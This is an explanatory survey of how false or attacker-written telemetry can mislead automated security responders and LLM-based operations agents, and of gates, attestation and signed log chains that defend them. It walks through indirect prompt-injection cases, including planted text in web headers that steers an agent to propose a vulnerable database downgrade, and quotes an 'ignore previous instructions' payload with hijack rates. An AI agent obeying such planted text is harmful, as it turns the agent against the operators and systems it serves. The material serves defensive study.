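# Integrity of inputs to automated decision systems

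## What automated responders take on trust

An automated responder is software that reads data about a computer system and takes or proposes actions on that system. Organisations use responders to block network addresses, isolate infected machines, restart failed services and roll back faulty updates. Their inputs are mostly telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces a system records about its own operation) and alerts, which a rule or detector raises when something needs attention. Researchers who study the integrity of these inputs ask what an attacker gains by writing or altering them, and which checks would detect the tampering. The gain can be large because a responder usually has more power over the system than the attacker does. For example, an attacker who cannot log in to a firewall may be able to influence a responder that has access to it.

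### From record to action

The loop runs through recording, alerting, deciding and acting. For example, a sensor program on a company's file server, FS-7, writes a record each time an account renames a file and sends the records to a central store. A rule in the store counts them and raises an alert when one account renames more than, say, 500 files in a minute, because ransomware commonly renames files as it encrypts them. The responder receives the alert, looks up further records about the server and the account and, if its conditions are met, instructs the network switch to disconnect FS-7.

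Many organisations run this loop in a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch their systems for attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes the two products involved. A SIEM platform collects and analyses logs and raises alerts. A SOAR platform then applies "playbooks", predefined responses that can quarantine a system, block its traffic or revoke a user's credentials.

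Teams that keep IT services running use a similar loop for faults, and newer versions replace the playbook with a language model. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues divide such an agent's run into activation, when an alert starts the agent; analysis, when it queries telemetry over several rounds; and solution, when it gives a diagnosis and a remedy to an engineer or to another agent that carries out the remedy. A playbook typically reads a few fixed fields, whereas the language-model agent reads whatever its queries return, including free text.

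Earlier work on these agents, Pasquini and colleagues observe, assumed that telemetry was "faithful and trustworthy". Those two words cover several different properties.

### Five properties of a record

Suppose the store holds records of one account renaming 600 files on FS-7 between 02:00 and 02:10.

| Property | What it means here | How it can fail while others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed, removed or added records without authority | A technician without authority corrects a wrong server name in the store: the record is now true, and altered |
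| Authenticity of the source | The records came from the sensor on FS-7 | Another machine sends records under FS-7's name, and they arrive unaltered |
| Freshness | The records describe the present and are not a replay | Someone resends genuine records from last month's ransomware incident |
| Completeness | No record from those ten minutes is missing | An administrator switches the sensor off for maintenance from 02:03 to 02:06 |
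| Truth | The account did rename the files | An intruder makes the sensor report renames that never happened, and the sensor signs and sends them on time |

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, points out that authenticity depends on integrity, because nobody can verify the origin of altered data. Integrity does not require authenticity, since the glossary defines data integrity only as the constancy of the values, regardless of what they represent or how trustworthy their source is. The glossary also notes that data with a verified origin may date from any time in the past, so last month's records would pass a check of origin.

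Common tools tend to secure one or two of these properties, and people can easily assume they secure more. *Modelstamp* (2026) examines these gaps for machine-learning files that a program checks before loading. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, can show that the file matches the fingerprint on record, but an attacker who replaces both will pass the check. A code computed with a secret key stops that attacker, but anyone who shares the key can produce valid codes, and an old file with its old code still passes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that, for signed statements about where an image came from, a valid signature ties unmodified data to a key but does not show whether the statement is true.

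Logs can be incomplete even without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage accounts on a Windows network, and so has a blind spot over the other two. Relays between sensor and reader may also alter, drop or delay data, as *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) sets out for networked sensors. If the rename records reach the store twenty minutes late, they may be authentic, unaltered and complete, but useless for stopping the encryption.

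### What an attacker can control

The easiest input for an attacker to control is text that the system then records faithfully. In telemetry injection, an attacker uses a system's ordinary public interface to make it record text or values the attacker has chosen. Pasquini and colleagues illustrate this with a web request for a product that does not exist. The attacker puts a sentence in the header field where a browser normally names the page it came from, and the application logs an error that quotes the field. The attack requires no account or inside knowledge, only a target with a public interface and at least one kind of telemetry that copies something from it.

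Cloud storage has the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, note that clients choose the names of stored objects and the text that identifies their software, and that providers record both verbatim, as they should. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry in general as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". On FS-7 the channel would be a file name, if customers can upload files. All five properties would still hold after the attack, because a customer really did upload a file with that name. The attacker gains little against a plain playbook, because the rule that counts renames ignores the wording, but gains more against a system that interprets what the name says.

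Older log-injection attacks often broke the format of a log, for example to forge an extra entry. Strict formatting stops those attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting a well-formed sentence in a field meant for text. Attackers can also use inputs other than logs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services. It classes support tickets, chat transcripts and outside documents as untrusted inputs too. It rates internal runbooks, the written procedures for on-call staff, as only semi-trusted because they go stale and an attacker can poison them.

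An attacker can also raise a real alert through their own behaviour. Someone with an ordinary account on FS-7 could rename 600 of their own harmless files and trigger a ransomware alert when there is no ransomware. The attacker needs only enough access to do whatever the rule watches for, which here means an account that can rename files. An alert on web errors requires only an internet connection. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues describe, 100 requests for a missing page raise an alert for excessive errors, which starts the agent that will read the planted text. Checks on the data cannot catch this kind of attack because the data are accurate. In the FS-7 example, the mistake is inferring ransomware from the renaming. An overnight archiving job could lead a responder to make the same mistake without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured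 platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate the system.

Altering the sensors, channels or stores takes far more access, such as administrator rights on the server, a position on the network path or write permission on the store. Molina-Markham and colleagues and Burbano and colleagues each assumed an intruder who already had such privileges in an earlier attack on automated network defenders. The properties an intruder can break depend on their position. An intruder in the store can edit and delete data, and the Australian guidance describes deleting logs as a tactic for keeping access to a network. An intruder on the channel can also delay and replay data. An intruder at the sensor can break truth while leaving the other four properties intact.

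*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An adversary feeds in false failure reports for a sound cryptography library and marks a malicious one as successful, so the agent begins to recommend the malicious one.

Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, called the telemetry attack of Pasquini and colleagues an "input integrity attack". The name fits if integrity means trustworthiness in general, but not if it means that data is unaltered, because the attack does not alter existing data. Tamper-proof logging protects mainly against attackers who alter the logs, and they need the most access.

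### Harmful actions and missing ones

False inputs can trigger a harmful action or suppress a needed one. Bilal and colleagues describe these harms in cloud operations as speeding up a bad remedy and delaying a correct one.

With FS-7, the first harm is that the responder isolates a healthy server. The attacker was not authorized to use the switch but got the responder to use it, a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy. The result can be worse than an outage if the remedy is to downgrade a package to a version with a known vulnerability, because the responder then opens the system to the attacker.

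The second harm is that ransomware encrypts FS-7 while the responder does nothing. An intruder can cause this by deleting the rename records, or by raising so many false alarms that staff miss the real one. If the responder is an agent that reads file names, a name that gives an innocent explanation for the renaming might be enough. Bilal and colleagues describe another method, which is to plant documents that make an agent refuse repeatedly until incident handling stalls. Suppressing a response is also harder to notice than triggering a wrong one, which leaves a server disconnected.

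Preventing one of the two harms can make the other easier to cause. A gate is a component outside the responder's reasoning that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action. It can prevent wrong isolations by withholding the action whenever a check on the inputs fails (deny by default), but an attacker who wants inaction then only has to make a check fail.

### The case for leaving the person out

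The argument for automation is speed. Attackers automate, and a playbook can keep pace with them where an analyst cannot. The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes this argument and still holds that playbooks do not replace human responders. Going further, and letting the responder isolate FS-7 without asking anyone, rests on four assumptions:

1. The inputs describe the world.
2. The sources fail independently.
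3. Silence means health.
4. The actions can be undone.

A person could check the first assumption by phoning the account's owner, but requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone will. Pasquini and colleagues assume that an engineer may review the agent's proposal, so their attacker chooses a false remedy that resembles a common, valid one. An engineer who approves it based on the same telemetry is trusting the same records as the agent.

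A second source is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Bilal and colleagues note that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. Suppose the rename count and a measure of disk activity are each wrong one time in a hundred. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together one time in ten thousand. If a single faulty sensor supplies both, the figure may be closer to one in a hundred. If an intruder controls that sensor, error rates measured in normal operation no longer apply.

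A lack of data from FS-7 could mean a quiet night, a failed sensor, deleted records, or a server that nobody ever connected to the store. The Australian guidance warns that incomplete data produces no alert during a real incident, and that security teams may have come to rely on the alerts.

Reversing an action does not always undo its effects. Bilal and colleagues separate actions with well-tested rollback from those with lasting side effects, such as changes to a database's structure, and want each organisation to write this division into enforced policy rather than the model's prompt. Isolation seems to belong to the first group because an engineer can reconnect FS-7 in a minute, but the company may lose the orders it could not process in the meantime. Similarly, reinstalling the newer package does not remove an attacker who got in through the older one.

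### Biba's rule, and evidence that reads as instruction

Kenneth Biba set out a rule for the first assumption in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force on protecting military computers from sabotage. The report lists "the supplying of false data" among the threats. Put simply, the rule is that low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity decisions. Integrity here means trustworthiness, which Shirey defines separately as "source integrity".

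Every program *s* and every data object *o* receives an integrity level, written *i*. Under the strict version of the policy:

- *s* may read *o* only if *i(s) ≤ i(o)*;
- *s* may modify *o* only if *i(o) ≤ i(s)*.

A further condition bars a program from invoking another program of higher integrity. Suppose a program *s* reads object *o₁* and writes object *o₂*. The conditions on reading and writing give *i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁)*. The same inequality holds at every later step, so information never reaches an object of higher integrity than the one it started from.

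The consequence for FS-7 is severe. The network switch's configuration is high-integrity, so a responder that changes it must be high-integrity too, and may not read file names that customers wrote. MITRE's report acknowledges that this strict policy makes many objects unreadable, and offers two looser ones. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level then drops to the lowest level it has read. A responder that opened a customer-written log could not isolate servers until someone restarted it. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must validate what it reads. A responder that reads logs of mixed origin and then reconfigures a switch is in effect working under the ring policy, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

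All of these policies depend on people assigning levels correctly. A web server's log, for example, looks like the company's own data, but much of its text may come from strangers.

Biba's report treats executing a program as a kind of reading, since a machine has to read instructions to run them. With a language model, reading can also turn into executing, because the model receives its task, rules and evidence as one sequence of text with no reliable barrier between them. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read while working. Zhang and colleagues describe prompt injection as a breach of the boundary between data and instructions. In one of their examples, an agent searches a mailbox and finds an email containing a statement that the search failed and a request to delete a project folder.

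Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an order. The payloads of Pasquini and colleagues offer a plausible but false diagnosis and a remedy, for instance that a compatibility problem calls for a downgrade to MySQL 5.5, a version of a common database program with a known vulnerability. The agent keeps working on its operators' task, but with an answer supplied by the attacker. Separating instructions from data would not be enough to prevent this, because the payload works even when the agent treats it as data.

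Manivannan and Alharthi propose applying something close to Biba's labels to each field. The software may group events by fields that the cloud provider derives itself, such as the credential behind a request. It should pass client-supplied fields to the model only after shortening them, escaping them and marking them as data. Their prototype applies this division when it groups events, but they state that it implements none of the rest. None of the six earlier systems in their comparison treated telemetry as untrusted.

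## What proofs of safety assume about inputs

A language model may act on whatever text it reads, so many designers let it only propose actions and have a gate block those that fixed rules forbid. In the earlier example of the company network, the gate might block a proposal to disconnect the file server FS-7 while its standby, the machine that takes over its work, is down.

### An untrusted proposer behind a small gate

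The design goes back to the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in 1972 in a study for the US Air Force. Every access must pass through this checking component, which attackers cannot alter and which is small enough to verify. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows the policy and can influence the instructions and data the agent receives, but cannot bypass the monitor or change its rules.

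Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the work into three steps. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a deterministic checker with no language model in it allows or denies the proposal, and a trusted adapter carries out the allowed action. They prove that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the checker denies. The proof assumes nothing about how well the model resists planted text.

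Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tested a gate of this kind on the control of a household battery. A trusted verifier simulates each proposed plan and rejects any step that would break a limit, and a trusted solver supplies a safe action instead. One language model broke the limits in 98% of episodes when it controlled the battery directly, and in none when its plans went through the gate. An adversary that wrote proposals with full knowledge of the verifier also caused no violations.

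Commercial versions also exist, including one that Amazon Web Services announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, a policy language whose developers have used the proof checker Lean to prove properties of a formal model of the language.

These guarantees cover anything the model might propose, but they assume the gate's other inputs are correct. Bhattarai and Vu's checker bases its decisions partly on a "context" that includes identities and labels. Zhou and colleagues' verifier starts its simulation from the battery's current state. If a faulty sensor reports a full battery as half full, the verifier may approve more charging.

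The gate may even get its facts from the model it is supposed to constrain. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, from an order quantity, which the model supplies when it calls a tool. A sample rule in the same article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order and reads the order date from the tool call. If planted text leads the model to supply a later date, the rule will not stop the refund. Cedar's security guidance makes users responsible for protecting the data behind each decision from attackers.

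### The proof with clean inputs, and without them

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, put the quality of the inputs into the proof itself. They study access control, where an untrusted model decides whether to grant requests. For a responder, a request is a proposed action together with the facts about it, and a grant lets the action go ahead. Their proof uses four objects:

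- *x* is a request with its true attributes, such as "disconnect FS-7, standby down".
- *H*, the hard-deny set, contains the requests that the gate must never grant.
- *α(x)* is the view of the request that the gate receives, which may be corrupted.
- *L(x)* is the model's decision.

The gate looks only at *α(x)*. If the view matches a deny rule, the gate refuses or escalates. Otherwise it returns *L(x)* unchanged.

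Lemma 1 assumes that the gate's code is correct and runs on every request, and that the view is clean, meaning that *α(x)* looks forbidden exactly when *x* is in *H*. Under these assumptions, the gate grants nothing in *H*, because it never uses the model's decision when the view looks forbidden.

The second part of the lemma is that the gate changes nothing outside *H*, so it doesn't prevent harms that its designers failed to list. For example, Pasquini and colleagues' attack induces a downgrade to a vulnerable version of MySQL, which a gate with rules only about disconnecting servers would allow.

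Proposition 1 drops the assumption of a clean view and keeps the assumption about the code. Let *ε* be the hiding rate, the probability that a forbidden request does not look forbidden to the gate:

*ε* = Pr[*α(X)* does not look forbidden | *X* is in *H*]

Then the probability of a wrongful grant is at most the hiding rate:

Pr[grant | *X* is in *H*] ≤ *ε*

The proof splits forbidden requests by whether they still look forbidden at the gate. A share 1 − *ε* do, and the gate grants none of them. The remaining share *ε* go to the model, which grants them with some probability *p*. The probability that a forbidden request is granted is therefore *εp*, which cannot exceed *ε* because *p* is at most 1. It equals *ε* when the model grants every forbidden request that the corruption has hidden.

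With a hiding rate of 2%, the gate refuses 9,800 of 10,000 forbidden requests and passes the other 200 to the model. If the model grants a tenth of those, it makes 20 wrongful grants, but a model under an attacker's control can grant all 200.

The bound does not cover corruption that makes permitted requests look forbidden. Such corruption cannot cause a wrongful grant. In a test by Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, it made 44% of the requests outside *H* look forbidden, and the gate still granted nothing in *H*. But it can block an action a responder needs to take. For example, if FS-7's standby falsely appears to be down, the gate will not isolate FS-7. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore report the two error rates separately, since a combined figure would mix wrongful grants with wrongful refusals.

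Lemma 1 and Proposition 1 are short, and the authors claim no novelty for the lemma. The two results are useful because they show what belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its safety guarantee to hold. The trusted base includes the gate's code and the store that supplies the attributes. *Proof of Execution* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents' actions, and its bound includes named error terms for deployment assumptions such as the completeness of the trace.

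### When the attacker chooses which requests to corrupt

The hiding rate is an average over the requests a system receives in use. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 forbidden requests concern FS-7, and that an intruder controls only the status report of FS-7's standby. The intruder can hide all 200. The average is still 2%, but the hiding rate for FS-7 is 100%, and FS-7 may be the only server the intruder cares about. Proposition 1 still holds, but it provides almost no information about the server under attack.

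A corruption rate measured before the attack is worse still, because the attack changes it. Even if corruption were random, an attacker could keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success and the model grants every request that reaches it, 35 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one wrongful grant.

It seems more useful to check, for each deny rule, who can write the fields it reads. If an outsider or a low-privilege account can change a field so that the rule no longer matches, the rule offers little protection against them, however rare such changes are in normal operation.

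The highest hiding rate that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured was 0.598, in a test where attributes were missing from the gate's input. They used a synthetic policy of 15 rules that they wrote themselves, and they state that nothing in this part of their work is evidence about real policies. The rate also depends on the corruption they chose to simulate. It is therefore not an estimate of the share of forbidden actions that deployed gates let through.

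How many of the hidden requests turned into grants depended heavily on the model:

| Corruption in the synthetic test | Hiding rate | Wrongful grants, honest model | Wrongful grants, model that always grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing attributes | 0.598 | 0.028 | 0.598 |
| Out-of-date policy | 0.148 | 0.029 | 0.148 |

An honest model refused most of the requests that the gate missed. A responder cannot count on these refusals if the attacker can write the telemetry that both the model and the gate read, because the same planted telemetry might mislead the model and hide the facts from the gate.

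Missing attributes are dangerous because many deny rules match only when a particular fact is present. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, call the resulting attack attribute hiding. In their example, company A lets its workers read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor B. A user who works for both can gain access by hiding the record of the job at B. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) cites a standard that would prevent this by allowing an incomplete request to succeed only if the complete one would have.

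A gate that denies by default can still fail to meet this standard. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. But if a rule causes an error, for instance by reading a missing attribute, Cedar skips it. If the skipped rule is a "forbid" rule, a broad "permit" rule can let through a request that the "forbid" rule was meant to block. The designers considered refusing requests whenever any rule fails, but decided against it because one faulty new rule could make a working application deny everything. Applications can inspect the errors and refuse requests themselves.

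Cedar's validator can warn an author who reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. In the refund rule, the author needs to permit a refund only if the order has a date within the last 90 days, so that Cedar denies a refund by default when the date is missing. The more obvious repair, forbidding a refund if the order has a date and that date is more than 90 days ago, removes the error but doesn't stop a refund for an order with no date.

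### Deny rules that forbid too much

A gate can also apply the wrong rules to perfect data. People usually write a hard-deny set by reading a prose policy, and the proofs treat that set as given. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how often such rules forbid something the policy allows.

They used five public access-control policies that they had not written, each with a prose description and a formal set of rules. One author and three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) wrote deny rules from the prose. The models saw the descriptions and the lists of attributes, but not the formal rules or any results. The author had seen the results of the checks.

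The researchers then enumerated every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, and called a deny rule unsound if it covered any request that the formal policy grants. They did this because sampling can easily miss errors. If a rule wrongly covers 400 requests out of 600,000, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all 400 about half the time.

Only two of the five descriptions contained explicit restrictions, such as "only X may do Y". Of the deny rules based on those sentences, 70% of the author's (16 of 23) were unsound, compared with 50%, 58% and 66% of the three models'. If deployed unchecked, the four full sets of rules would have denied between 16% and 78% of what the two policies grant, depending on the policy and the writer.

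The errors came mostly from missing context. One description states that only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices. Read by itself, the sentence forbids everyone else to view them, but another rule lets auditors read invoices. Other rules of this kind accounted for 97% of the conflicts. A responder's runbook could cause the same problem. If someone copied a line such as "only the database team may disconnect a server" from the chapter on databases into the gate without the chapter heading, the gate would stop the responder from isolating FS-7.

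Ordinary testing may make the bad rules look better if it measures only wrongful grants. With a trained model behind the gate on one policy, the unchecked rules cut wrongful grants from 30% to 8% of the requests that should fail, while the sound rules alone cut them only to 28%. But the unchecked rules also withheld 54% of the requests that should succeed.

The opposite mistake also occurred in twelve of the models' 113 rules, which matched no request and so passed the soundness check while protecting nothing. One of these rules restricted registered private receivers of documents, but every private receiver in the data was unregistered.

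Two policies and four writers are too few to estimate how common these errors are, and all three models came from one company. The mistakes are certain, though, because the researchers checked every request. They also matter beyond the study, since AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes a service that turns English sentences into Cedar rules, including "forbid" rules. AWS runs automated checks for conflicts between rules. A soundness check also needs a formal statement of what the responder should be able to do, which may be harder to provide because a team may have only its runbooks.

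### Signed facts and true facts

If the gate's guarantee depends on the facts it receives, the gate could require evidence for them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes institutional attestation, a scheme modelled on doctors' prescriptions for controlled drugs, which depend on records and licences that other bodies vouch for. The agent plans freely but holds no credentials for high-risk actions. To take one, it declares the action and receives a random identifier from a central hub. It then collects signed statements from independent sources. Each statement carries the identifier and an expiry time.

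To put new software into production, for example, an agent needs statements from the test system, the code-review system and the security scanner. The hub checks that no statement is missing or expired and that each has a valid signature and the right identifier. It applies the policy, which denies by default, only after these checks pass. The agent cannot forge a statement because it lacks the sources' keys, and it cannot reuse one from an earlier action because the identifier would not match.

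Applied to FS-7, the scheme might require one statement from the sensor about the renamed files and another from the standby that it is running. The scheme checks where the statements came from and whether anyone has altered them, and it limits how old they can be. Salfeld-Nebgen states that the hub verifies that a source signed a fact but cannot verify that the fact is true. The hub would therefore accept false reports from a compromised sensor, as would any system that relies on signed telemetry.

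The scheme also assumes that the sources are independent. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* that a second component adds no real separation if one party can manufacture all the inputs it accepts. The sensor and the standby may sign with different keys, but if one administrator account can reconfigure both, an intruder with that account can produce both statements, and counting signatures would overstate the protection.

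Even true statements from independent sources may not justify the action. When a customer renames harmless files to trigger the alert, both statements are true, but the hub approves an unnecessary disconnection. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the related limit that an agent can satisfy every requirement for an action and still request it for the wrong reason. The proposal includes a proof of concept and worked examples, but no measurements of how it performs under attack.

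### The gap between check and use

A fact can also be true when the gate checks it and false when the action takes effect. Suppose the standby signs a statement at 02:10 that it is running, and the gate approves isolating FS-7. At 02:11 the standby fails, or an attacker shuts it down. At 02:12 the switch disconnects FS-7, and the company has no file server. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

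Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times limit the gap but do not close it, since a statement that is valid for five minutes leaves up to five minutes in which the world can change. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short validity period or a fresh check immediately before the action. However, because the hub rejects expired statements, an attacker who can delay messages could block the action by holding up statements with short validity periods until they expire.

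Agents that use language models have this flaw in practice. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks in which something an agent checks, such as a file or a reply from another program, may change before the agent uses it. They combined rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that the check and the use happen in one call. Together, these defences reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports later work that found the same flaw to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

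Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati list the absence of these races and of replayed data among their assumptions. Their proofs therefore cover the gate's decision at the moment of the check, and a designer has to argue separately that the facts will hold until the action is complete. That is feasible when the system can lock the relevant state, as a database can lock a record during an update, but no lock can keep FS-7's standby from failing.

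## What signatures, complete records and origin labels can establish

Each signed statement in a scheme like Salfeld-Nebgen's certifies one fact. A responder usually reads a stream of records, so it also needs a way to detect whether any have been removed. Since the 1990s, engineers have protected logs by numbering, signing and chaining the entries. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) applies these methods to telemetry for AI agents in a design called the Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP), and proves what a responder can conclude when it finds no record of an event.

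### Building the chain

Suppose the sensor program on the file server FS-7 produces records 101 to 110 and sends them in three batches: 101–105, 106–107 and 108–110. ATP then works as follows:

1. The sensor gives each record the next number in an unbroken sequence. A header on each batch gives the first number and the count of records.
2. The sensor hashes each record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. For batch 2, *M₂* = H(H(*r₁₀₆*) ‖ H(*r₁₀₇*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings.
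3. The sensor hashes the header, the previous batch's root and the new Merkle root together. In simplified form, the root of batch 2 is *R₂* = H(header₂ ‖ *R₁* ‖ *M₂*).
4. The sensor signs *R₂* with its private key and sends the batch.
5. A separate program, the collector, checks the signature, the numbering and the link to *R₁*. It adds the batch to the store only if all of them are correct.
6. From time to time, the collector signs a checkpoint containing the highest record number and the latest batch root it has accepted. It keeps checkpoints outside the store, so that someone who breaks into the store cannot change them.
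7. When a responder asks for records, a verifier repeats the checks, compares the store with the latest checkpoint and reports one of four statuses: complete, truncated, tampered or gap.

All this adds less than one byte per record when a batch holds 256 records.

### Edited, missing and deleted records

Suppose an intruder who can write to the store but has no keys changes the account name in record 103. This changes the record's hash, *M₁* and *R₁*. The intruder can recompute these values but cannot sign the new *R₁*, and batch 2 still contains the old *R₁*, so the verifier reports tampering.

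If the intruder removes only record 106, the check also fails, because record 107 alone does not produce *M₂* and the header specifies two records. If the intruder removes all of batch 2, the two remaining batches still have valid signatures, but the verifier reports a gap because the record numbers jump from 105 to 108 and batch 3 links to a root that is no longer in the store.

Deleting the last three records is harder to detect. Records 101 to 107 still form a valid chain with no missing numbers, and nothing in them shows that more records followed, so the verifier needs the checkpoint. If the checkpoint gives 110 as the highest number, the verifier reports the truncation. If the collector issued its last checkpoint between records 107 and 108, the verifier cannot detect the deletion.

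He and Yu acknowledge that ATP can detect the deletion of records from the end of a log only if the latest checkpoint covers those records. Their cost estimate assumes a checkpoint every 1,024 records. A quiet server producing ten records an hour would then reach a checkpoint about every four days. Deletion of the newest records, which a responder usually needs most, could therefore go undetected.

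### When silence counts as evidence

Many responders treat silence as a sign of health. If a search for rename records on FS-7 finds nothing, the responder closes the alert. He and Yu's theorem sets out when such an empty result proves something. Suppose a query looks for a certain kind of event on certain machines between times *t₁* and *t₂*. The record is complete for that query if:

1. every batch that covers the interval has a valid signature;
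2. every batch links correctly to the one before it;
3. no sequence number is missing;
4. the verifier has the definition of the record's fields;
5. the highest sequence number agrees with an independent checkpoint.

If all five conditions hold and an exact search for an event returns nothing, then no such event "was observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation" during the interval. The conditions ensure that the verifier has every accepted record, and the search examines all of them, so it would have found a match.

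The theorem does not cover events that the sensor never observed. If the sensor stops monitoring from 02:03 to 02:06 without restarting, it assigns no numbers to the renames it misses. Record 106 still follows record 105, so the verifier detects no gap.

The theorem also does not cover records that the collector has not yet accepted. Suppose an intruder blocks FS-7's connection to the collector after record 107. Records 108 to 110 wait in the sensor's buffer, while the store and the checkpoint agree because both end at 107. He and Yu's conditions do not explicitly require a record or a checkpoint from after *t₂*. A responder that wants to rely on silence up to 02:10 should therefore also wait for a signed record that the same sensor made after 02:10, even if it only confirms that the sensor is running. The responder should also extend its search in both directions by the largest error the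 sensor's clock may have, for example two seconds.

With these precautions, a responder that finds no renames in a record can tell whether the record is complete and close the alert only if it is.

### What the tests covered

He and Yu made 500 changes to stored data by flipping bits, removing records, creating gaps between batches and cutting off endings, and the verifier detected them all. They also asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had suffered faults while a neighbouring service was failing. The agents wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases with ordinary telemetry and in none with ATP. In 30 more trials, the researchers made the network drop data, and the verifier reported a gap 28 times and a truncated record twice.

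The 500 detections mainly show that the software performs its checks correctly, since the design should catch every change of these kinds. They provide little evidence about attackers who get around the checks. He and Yu exclude four such cases from their guarantee: a compromised source machine, a stolen signing key, a dishonest collector, and an application that omits an event before the sensor can record it. An intruder with administrator rights on FS-7 might cause several of these at once.

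In another test, He and Yu put 50 texts containing hostile instructions into web headers and error traces, then gave the telemetry to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The texts hijacked the agent 39 times when it read plain logs and 31 times when it read logs in a common structured format. They never succeeded in 50 trials with each of the two ATP configurations.

Signatures contributed little to this result. ATP puts events into typed fields and stores free text separately, where the agent can request it. In 48 of the 50 trials in each configuration, the agent never opened the planted text. In the other two, it opened the text, which carried markers identifying it as untrusted, and did not obey it. He and Yu describe the markers as a mitigation and not a guarantee. AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, also limits the free text that reaches an agent.

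He and Yu quote only one hostile text, a crude order to ignore previous instructions and report that the system is healthy. A plausible false diagnosis, like those Pasquini and colleagues wrote, might succeed more often once an agent opens the text. Even for the attacks tested, zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

### A valid signature on a false reading

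Suppose an intruder with administrator rights makes the sensor produce records 101 to 110, which falsely report that one account renamed 600 files on FS-7. The sensor numbers and signs the records, the collector accepts them, and a checkpoint confirms number 110. The verifier correctly reports that the record is complete, and the responder then isolates a healthy server.

No check on the record alone can distinguish a true report from a false one, because the two could consist of exactly the same bytes. A responder needs other information, such as a report from a second source.

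An attacker may not need to control a sensor to distort what it records. In *SECTRACER*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) present a system that reconstructs intrusions from network data. They assume that attackers cannot tamper with the programs that collect the data but can distort what those programs observe. Their example is ARP spoofing, in which an attacker on a local network claims another machine's address to divert its traffic. A collector may record this traffic faithfully but attribute it to the wrong machine.

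Alam (2026), in *PECR*, examines what such attacks would do to a system that decides which software vulnerabilities a company should fix first. PECR is a scoring method for networks that connect many branch offices under central control. Because it uses live telemetry, an attacker who influences the telemetry could push a dangerous vulnerability down the queue. The assumed attacker controls a source and can submit, delay, suppress or corrupt its reports, but cannot forge reports from uncompromised sources. Alam sets out five attacks, with controls for each and the risk that remains:

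| Attack | Main controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or replayed reports | Authentication, signed sequence numbers, comparison with independent traffic records | A compromised authoritative source can send plausible false reports |
| Valid reports that contradict each other | Keeping the highest and lowest values, lowering the evidence rating, monitoring the rate of contradictions | A valid source can use up the analysts' time |
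| False information about network paths | Comparing intended rules with deployed ones, giving priority to rules that deny access | Someone who controls the policy system can make false views agree |
| Silencing or delaying a source | Alerts for missed reports, lower ratings for old evidence, review of the worst case | Staff may postpone items with low confidence |
| An insider who changes ratings | Version history, separation of duties, permanent decision records | An authorised person can misuse their role |

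Alam presents this analysis as a design argument and did not test the attacks. The attacks include forgery, but an attacker can also weaken the evidence without writing anything false, by silencing a source.

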